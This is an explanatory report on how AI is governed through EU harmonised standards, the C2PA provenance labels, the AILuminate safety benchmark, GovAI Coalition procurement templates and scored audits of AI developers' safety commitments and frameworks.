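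The AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It requires providers to manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight, but it mostly doesn't explain how. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail. It then checks each finished standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the standard "harmonised" under the Act.

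A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard, but then has to demonstrate compliance by its own method. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, without an outside inspector, so the standard will often be the most detailed set of instructions anyone applies to the system.

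This gives a committee of private organisations unusual influence over questions of value. Measuring how often hiring software rejects women and men, for example, can't by itself determine what difference is acceptable. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that commentators have raised: standards bodies lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, and may be unable to get groups with opposing interests to agree on an answer.

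### The delay

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. By December 2026 the best-documented result was a single standard, EN 18286, on the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning a company's procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging what a system does.

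The committee had a lot to write, many people to satisfy and few existing texts that matched the Act. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on a late standard if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. A company could therefore have gained a presumption of conformity from a text with known faults. EN 18286 seems not to have needed the shortcut, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June.

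The EU then changed the law to allow for the delay. The duties on most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, which other EU safety laws already cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason. JTC 21 has no power over the Act's timetable, but its slow progress helped postpone providers' duties by 16 months.

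### Submitting a finished specification

JTC 1 has a faster route, the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) process, for specifications that another organisation has already written. The organisation must first win approval as a submitter. The Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that gives coalitions a legal home for writing specifications, won this approval in May 2020. It had to show that its process was neutral and that no one company could dominate it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization*.

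An approved submitter puts its specification into ISO's format and sends it to JTC 1 as a Draft International Standard, skipping the proposal, working draft and committee draft stages. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. They can comment on the specification or reject it, but they don't write it. If they approve it, ISO needs about eight weeks to process and translate the text.

The Foundation's first submission was OpenChain, which sets out what a company must do to comply with the licences of the open-source software it uses. It went to JTC 1 in May 2020 and became ISO/IEC 5230 in December. SPDX, a format for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, followed in June 2020. Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021) announced its publication as ISO/IEC 5962 on 10 September 2021. OpenChain took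 about seven months and SPDX about 15, both quicker than the normal process, but engineers had already worked on SPDX for more than a decade.

The PAS route makes attribution much easier than usual, because the coalition's text exists before the committee sees it and the two versions can be compared. However, the formal standard can fall behind the coalition's work. ISO's 2021 edition of SPDX stayed at version 2.2.1, while the coalition released version 3.0 in April 2024, adding ways to describe AI models and datasets. A buyer whose contract cites the 2021 edition is asking for a format that lacks these additions. Nobody appears to have submitted OpenSSF's model-signing specification by this route.

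### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has taken an AI-related specification further through the formal standards process than any other coalition discussed here. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021, under the Joint Development Foundation. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Its specification defines Content Credentials, signed labels that record the origin and editing history of an image, video or sound recording.

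Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture and an editor uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, such as the time and the device, and computes a hash of the image.
2. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, and stores them inside the image file as a manifest. A certificate identifies the key's owner.
3. The editing software adds a second manifest, which records the use of AI, contains a hash of the new image and refers back to the first manifest.
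4. A reader's software checks both signatures, compares the hash with the image, and looks up the certificates in a list of trusted issuers.

The method resembles model signing and has the same main limit, so a photograph of a staged scene can have valid credentials. The labels are also easy to lose, because a screenshot contains none of the original manifest and many websites delete such data when they compress an upload. C2PA therefore lets publishers add an invisible watermark, which software can use to find a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. A missing label doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures don't have one.

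C2PA took its specification to ISO's document management committee, TC 171, rather than SC 42. In 2025 it was still a draft, numbered ISO 22144. Some of its content reached a published standard sooner through JPEG Trust, which builds on C2PA's format. JTC 1's image-coding experts published JPEG Trust as ISO/IEC 21617-1 in January 2025. This is good evidence of uptake, although companies such as Adobe have long sent people to both kinds of committee.

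Legislators have required provenance labels without naming C2PA. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way but doesn't specify a format. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). California went further in AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body and show it to users, and they must not knowingly remove it. C2PA's format is the obvious candidate, and ISO approval would strengthen the case that it qualifies.

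The platforms' record before that duty was poor. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The newsletter Indicator ran a larger test the same year with about 500 AI-generated posts on several platforms, and found correct labels on roughly 30 per cent. Google and Meta sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time and had promised to label AI content, but their own services often failed to show users the label. Content Credentials have therefore succeeded with standards committees, but platforms applied them poorly, at least in 2025.

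### AILuminate

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that began by comparing the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. It covers 12 hazards in three groups:

- physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones
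- other harm: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy and violations of intellectual property
- harm that depends on the setting: sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law

The testers send the system about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret, so that developers can't train a model on the answers. Developers can practise on a separate set. Other AI models, tuned by MLCommons for the purpose, judge whether each answer breaks MLCommons's written rules. The grade depends on how the system compares with a reference made from two small, freely available models. The last column below is an illustration based on an assumed rate of 2 per cent unsafe answers from the reference.

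| Grade | Unsafe answers | If the reference fails on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | Below 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference's rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | Above 6% |

In this example, a system graded "good" could still give an unsafe answer to 360 of the 12,000 prompts. The first version tested only single questions, but a determined user will keep trying over a long conversation. It also provides little information about the dangers, apart from weapons, that frontier safety frameworks focus on.

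In AILuminate's first results, two of Anthropic's Claude models and smaller models from Google and Microsoft received "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model received "good". None received "excellent", and all of these models are now long out of date. The developers are AILuminate's most visible users, but several of them belong to MLCommons, so a 2024 agreement with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is better evidence of outside interest. The foundation, a government-backed body that develops testing tools, agreed to work with MLCommons on common benchmarks. AILuminate doesn't appear to have become a formal standard, and no law seems to require a particular grade. One obstacle to standardizing benchmarks formally is that testers need to replace prompts more often than a committee can vote.

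### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of their experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to get round this. The campaign group, which opposes corporate lobbying in the EU, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added people whom other members named in posts, and found a few more through conference pages and similar sources. It identified 143 people:

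| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent includes consultancies as well as corporations. Over half of the corporate experts worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them, while most European companies had one.

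The sample has gaps. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. Consultants also have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee online, since advertising a seat on JTC 21 can win them clients. This could bias the sample, although the researchers saw no reason to expect it. Some of the consultants may not have been working for large technology companies. It is fair to criticize the rules for not requiring them to declare their clients, but without that information their loyalties are unknown.

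In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, and that this was to be expected in highly technical work. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. A trade union representative leads the group, so it had no obvious motive to favour industry. But the results are on a closed platform, and the Commission didn't say how many experts had answered.

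The two counts may not conflict. If the consultants described themselves as independents, Corporate Europe Observatory's corporate share would fall to 38 per cent and the rest would be a majority. Participation may also have broadened. About 200 people from 22 countries, including civil society groups, attended the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

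Headcounts are a crude measure because national bodies cast the votes. Industry made up more than half of the mirror committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the rules require the head of a delegation to present its national committee's agreed position. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

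Smaller organisations do have some influence. The EU funds four bodies to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They have no vote, but one of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The workers' and consumers' bodies have to spread their funding over every subject that Europe standardises, and the workers' body, the trade union confederation, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work.

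Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission may have an opportunity to do so through its proposed new regulation on European standardisation, which Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of the open-technology group OpenForum Europe.

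### Where ISO/IEC 42001 and the European drafts came from

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Much of this structure comes from the template ISO uses for all its management standards, so neither the AI companies nor their coalitions invented it.

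The Frontier Model Forum and the GovAI Coalition can't have been sources for ISO/IEC 42001, because both began in the second half of 2023, when the text was nearly finished. The Partnership on AI is old enough, but no public record appears to link a passage of the standard to it. The evidence for individual companies is stronger. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, and a Huawei executive chaired SC 42. Of seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to JTC 21 with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. An editor can't overrule a committee, but does choose the wording that other members must argue to change. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said that companies also offer their internal policies as a first draft. A coalition's ideas could enter a standard the same way, under a member company's name, and only the company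 would appear in the public record.

ISO/IEC texts then shaped the European work. By June 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of them adopted from ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). In its autumn 2024 progress chart, the committee rated more than a third of the standards in development as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. To that extent, the companies that drafted texts in SC 42 also influenced the European drafts.

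American technology companies did not get their way on the most important standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, they pushed JTC 21 to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The argument took more than a year and was mainly about the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company selling hiring software could weigh the cost of reducing discrimination against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 went through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and writing the rest itself.

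The result, EN 18286, follows the structure of Article 17. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) calls it "regulation-born" and points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the compliance strategy that the Article requires. The draft included an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which helps companies that already use it. The main outline of EN 18286 therefore came from the legislature, and some of its content came from an international text that a Microsoft employee had edited. National bodies approved the whole standard. None of the coalitions described here has a documented role in developing it.

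## Procurement records: the GovAI Coalition of public agencies

A government can make its requirements for AI suppliers a condition of purchase without waiting for a formal standard. The GovAI Coalition writes forms and contract terms for this purpose. Several public bodies have copied them, and one city appears to have put a version into a contract that treats non-compliance as a serious breach. But the coalition has collected far fewer completed forms than it planned, and most of the vendors whose forms researchers examined did not report how well their products worked.

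### Origin and organisation

San José started the coalition because vendors were reluctant to answer its questions. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a similar case. An agency buying translation software was supposed to choose partly on performance, but one vendor said its accuracy figure was proprietary, so the agency could not compare that bid properly with the others. Doty worked for San José and helped to organise the coalition.

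At first only public agencies could take part, and 140 were doing so by late January 2024, according to slides by Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024). Officials from cities such as Long Beach, San Antonio and Cleveland led the groups that drafted the documents, and five San José employees coordinated the work. The coalition went public on 13 March 2024 with the AI FactSheet, a vendor agreement, an AI policy and manual, an incident response plan, and a template for describing how an agency uses AI.

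Companies, universities and civil society groups could then join, but only agencies could vote for the board. According to the City of San José, vendors may attend most activities but not those that might involve procurement, because taking part could disqualify them from bidding later.

The San Jose city council voted unanimously in April 2026 to make the coalition an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change, which should take about nine months, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. Board members will serve as individuals instead of representing their agencies. The coalition also plans to raise money from events, training and private sponsors. If those sponsors include AI vendors, the coalition will depend partly on companies whose contract terms it writes. This conflict of interest would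 be milder than the one at the Frontier Model Forum.

### The AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition compares its *FactSheet for AI Systems* to the nutrition label on food. A vendor fills it in during a purchase, or in advance for the coalition's registry of AI products. The table is based on the FactSheet.

| Field | What the vendor should disclose |
|---|---|
| Names, overview, purpose and intended domain | What the product does, function by function, with its options and default settings |
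| Training data | What data the vendor used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained and licensed all of it legally |
| Test data | The data and conditions used for testing |
| Model information | The general type of model, such as a large language model |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, and whether a customer can keep the old version |
| Inputs and outputs | What goes in, what comes out, and which other systems the product works with |
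| Performance metrics | The measures used, the current scores, and how a customer can monitor performance |
| Bias | The biases the product exhibits and how it handles them |
| Robustness | How it handles unusual cases, and whether human corrections help to recalibrate it |
| Optimal and poor conditions | When it works best, when it works badly, and what errors to expect |
| Explanation | How it explains its predictions, and whether users and the people affected can understand the results |
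| Jurisdiction considerations | Relevant local, state or industry rules |
| Data protection | The security frameworks the vendor follows and the certificates it holds |
| Impact questionnaire | Monitoring and human override, management of bias, studies the agency may read, ways to report problems, accessibility for disabled people, and the vendor's policy on responsible AI |

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) traces the coalition's form to model cards, short summaries of a model's performance and limits, and to a factsheet that IBM researchers proposed in 2019. The coalition adapted the idea for public buyers and got many agencies to agree on one set of questions, so that a vendor could prepare one set of answers for all of them. Vendors write their answers in open text boxes, and the coalition mostly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers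 are accurate.

### The vendor agreement

The vendor agreement, an addendum that an agency attaches to its purchase contract, turns some of these disclosures into promises. The draft of January 2024 began with a section on risk mitigation, followed by requirements on review, performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, explainability, notice, incident response, process, ongoing monitoring, training and auditing. The published version has ten such provisions, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), and requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date.

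Everett, a coalition member in Washington State, used similar terms in a contract with a supplier called Govstream. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* do not mention the coalition, but they refer to "Requirements for Companies When Operating AI Features". The equivalent heading in the coalition's draft was "Requirements for Contractors When Operating AI Systems". The clauses on performance, bias, human oversight and explainability also come in the same order, so Everett very probably adapted the coalition's text. Under the contract, Govstream has these duties:

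- **Risk:** It represents that the AI features suit the city's intended use and comply with the law, and must work with the city to reduce their risks.
- **Performance:** The measures include the true positive rate, the average percentage error and scores based on human judgement.
- **Bias:** It must give the city evidence that it manages bias effectively for the intended setting, and document how it does so.
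- **Human oversight:** It must let a person review and override the AI's outputs, and the person's decision takes precedence.
- **Explainability:** It must explain the AI feature clearly to the city.
- **Incidents:** When the city asks, it must investigate any suspected incident and promptly report what it finds. Near misses count, as do false information, harmful bias and the exposure of sensitive data.

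If Govstream breaks these terms, it commits a material breach, which in contract law is serious enough to justify remedies such as ending the contract. It must also cover the city against third-party claims arising from the breach. The city can order Govstream to stop using an AI feature immediately. If the city finds that the feature violates the requirements, Govstream has 30 days to assess and fix the problem. It must then prove that the feature is ready to use again or confirm that it is unsuitable.

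### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a city wants software to translate its council meetings live for residents. The steps below are illustrative and take some details from the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025).

1. **Scope of work.** The city describes what it needs, who will use it and how it will measure success. For translation, the D.C. handbook suggests checking cultural sensitivity and reading level as well as an automatic quality score.
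2. **Request for proposals.** The city invites bids and attaches a blank FactSheet and the vendor agreement, so that companies know the terms before they set a price.
3. **Bids.** Vendor A reports its accuracy in each language and describes its tests. Vendor B is cheaper but writes only that its accuracy is "industry-leading".
4. **Scoring.** D.C. allows up to 75 points for technical quality and 25 for price. If A earns 60 and 18, and B earns 40 and 25, A wins by 78 to 65. B's silence about accuracy has cost it more than its low price gained.
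5. **Contract.** The two sides negotiate. They sign an agreement that includes the addendum and requires A to keep its FactSheet accurate.
6. **Use.** Three months later, the software gives Vietnamese speakers the wrong deadline for a housing application. With terms like Everett's, the city can have the feature switched off and give A 30 days to fix it.

A sole-source purchase, in which an agency deals with one supplier without inviting rival bids, would have weakened the city's position. The city would have had no other FactSheet to compare with A's, and no other bidder to turn to if A rejected the addendum.

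### What the contract binds

The coalition warns that its templates are not legal advice, but they become binding once a vendor signs an agreement that includes them. Everett specified that its AI terms override any conflicting part of the contract, including the vendor's licence terms. Without that provision, a vendor could argue that its standard licence had cancelled the promises in the addendum.

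These promises bind one vendor to one agency. If Govstream sold the same product to a neighbouring town under its standard licence, the town could not rely on Everett's contract. Residents harmed by the product usually could not enforce the contract either, although they might have other legal claims. The agency has to notice a breach and be willing to act on it, which is difficult if its staff depend on the software every day.

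Small agencies also have little bargaining power. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed employees of seven cities and found that five of the cities could not develop their own AI. Such a city must accept a vendor's terms or go without AI. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns buyers that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract can't guarantee safety.

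Agencies have more bargaining power if they all make the same demands. Polsky and Doty argue that technology companies do not want to build different products for Los Angeles and San Francisco, and that state and local governments are important customers. The coalition also runs an AI Contract Hub with the company Pavilion, where agencies can find contracts that others have negotiated and, in some cases, buy under them. This could give a small town terms that only a large city could have negotiated.

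Sharing can also spread weak terms. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the wording of the first contract often becomes the template for every agency that joins it. Its researchers classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 77 per cent were boilerplate. Only about 2.4 per cent, or roughly 90 provisions, dealt with fairness and accountability, including bias testing, so more than half of the contracts must have had none. These were state contracts, and the coalition's members are mostly local agencies, but the findings suggest that terms like Everett's are still unusual.

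### Membership and reported use

The coalition grew from 140 agencies in January 2024 to more than 850 in August 2025. This count is somewhat inflated because the public membership list includes Los Angeles County six times, once as a county and five times as departments, and several cities twice. The list also includes a cemetery district and a mosquito control district, which probably buy much less AI than a large city. Agencies join by filling in a form, so membership is weak evidence that an agency uses the coalition's templates.

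In March 2024 the coalition set targets for vendors to submit 100 FactSheets to its registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. By August 2025 the registry had just over 50, about a quarter of the second target (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Some vendors may have given their FactSheets only to agencies, so the form could be more widely used than this count suggests. Nobody seems to have counted the vendors that refused to complete one.

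The coalition also wanted 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025. It later reported that members had written such policies, but did not say how many had. Many of these agencies might have written a policy anyway. In a poll that the GovAI Coalition presented in late 2023, 9.1 per cent of respondents already had a policy, 45.5 per cent were drafting one and 45.5 per cent planned to. Those percentages would fit a poll of only 11 people, so the poll is weak evidence about the whole membership, but it suggests that the coalition attracted agencies that had already decided to act. The templates probably saved them time and made their policies more alike.

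The evidence on contracts is similarly thin. The August 2025 slides report more than 100 shared contracts in one place and more than 50 contracts in the hub in another. A shared contract also may not contain the coalition's AI clauses.

### Who has copied the templates

Published documents are better evidence of uptake than these totals. D.C.'s handbook, which the mayor ordered in 2024, cites two of the coalition's guides. It includes a FactSheet template and an addendum whose section on contractors has almost the same heading as the one in the coalition's draft. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* is a near copy of the coalition's 2024 form, including the completed example that starts on page 4. Both governments are on the coalition's membership list, so this is evidence of uptake among members.

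The International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, is not on that list, but its *AI FactSheet* (2025) opens with the coalition's questions, word for word. This is uptake in the stricter sense, although ICMA serves the same local governments as the coalition does.

No state law or purchasing rule appears to copy the templates, and D.C.'s handbook is the closest equivalent. Even if a state adopted similar clauses, the coalition might not be the source. A group of public buyers in the European Union published draft model clauses for AI in September 2023, two months before the coalition's first meeting, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The coalition also matched its templates to federal guidance, so a state could arrive at much the same text by following that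 guidance.

### What vendors disclosed

Kuehnert and colleagues did the most thorough study of whether the FactSheet works. They examined 39 forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each form for how much it disclosed, using criteria that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had developed separately.

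Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". More than half of the vendors, 21, gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. The others said little about the data behind their results. One claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing", and none had tested its product on a public dataset.

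Some vendors treated the form as advertising. The coalition makes completed forms searchable, and one interviewee wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the company's product. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Some agencies didn't ask for much technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know how a product solved the problem and didn't care about the programming.

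The study also found that agencies used vague FactSheet answers as a starting point for further questions. One official said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the form for early conversations and relying on independent audits, trials or tests to judge quality. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone.

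The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, volunteered in the coalition and recruited people who were already active in it. This probably made the interviewees more favourable to the FactSheet than typical vendors or officials, which makes the poor scores more striking. The study can't show whether vendors disclosed more than they would have without the form, because it had no comparison group.

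All nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 200 people or fewer. Companies of this size often build their products on a large developer's model, and several said they could not describe its training data because they had never seen it. A city can make such a supplier promise many things, but the supplier can't hold OpenAI or Google to those promises unless they agree.

The American federal government, a far larger buyer than any city, has met the same objection. In 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages much of its purchasing, asked for comments on a draft clause for AI contracts. CGP, a trade association of government contractors, responded in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that several requirements assumed the contractor owned and operated the underlying language model. Most contractors don't, and CGP argued that they cannot guarantee the model's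 neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content.

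## Scored audits: whether companies do what they promised

Hardly anyone can enforce the voluntary promises that AI developers make to governments and the public, so researchers have started grading developers on published evidence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) usually score higher than other companies, except on transparency, but the grades can't show that the FMF is the reason. By mid-2026, four of its six members had weakened a central promise in their safety frameworks, which was to pause if a model became too dangerous.

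### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government created no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

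The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
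| Have testers attack models to find flaws | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The very low score for protecting weights matters because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The study's abstract gives an even lower average, 17 per cent, because Palantir has full marks in the study's tables but zero in its text. With either score for Palantir, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have good defences that they prefer not to describe, and the commitment didn't require them to publish anything about security. However, for every question about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

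The high score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because half the companies received credit despite having no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

Vague promises were hard to score. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta earned this point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights had little to do with their business. None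 of the scores discussed here cover the White House Joint Commitment of September 2026, which is a separate and more recent document.

### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has made the most detailed study of frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave a company that says it "may" do something a lower score than one that says it "will".

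Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by using ideas that their competitors have already published.

The frameworks were particularly weak on the questions that matter most when a company is under pressure. None reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. The median score for dealing with loss of control over a model was 6 per cent. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found that companies lacked clear methods for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

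These percentages are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that a young industry will fall short of industries that have managed risk for decades. They also graded only the frameworks, and only on whether a process was present, so a company could score well for setting a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also has a stake in some of the results. The criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

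Different rubrics can produce very different rankings. Meta scored 21 per cent in this study and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

The evaluator METR compares frameworks without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features and shows which companies' policies include each one. The features include testing at several stages of a model's life, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a process for updating the policy. METR also found that NVIDIA and Cohere pay more attention to risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Companies can agree on what a safety framework should cover long before they agree on the details, so METR's findings are compatible with SaferAI's. METR records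 what companies intend to do, and SaferAI grades how firmly and precisely they commit to it.

### Two indices over time

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts examined evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. They gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the grades on a scale where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F. The earlier scores below come from the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

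| Company | FMF member | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | No | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
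| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03, and one passage of the July edition still gives it a C+. Between the editions, the Future of Life Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and on major safety incidents. The larger falls are also hard to interpret. xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey for the July edition, although it had answered earlier ones, and taking part is one of the indicators.

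The Institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest, but some have other roles in the policy debate. Robert Trager also works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one reviewer was unusually harsh or lenient.

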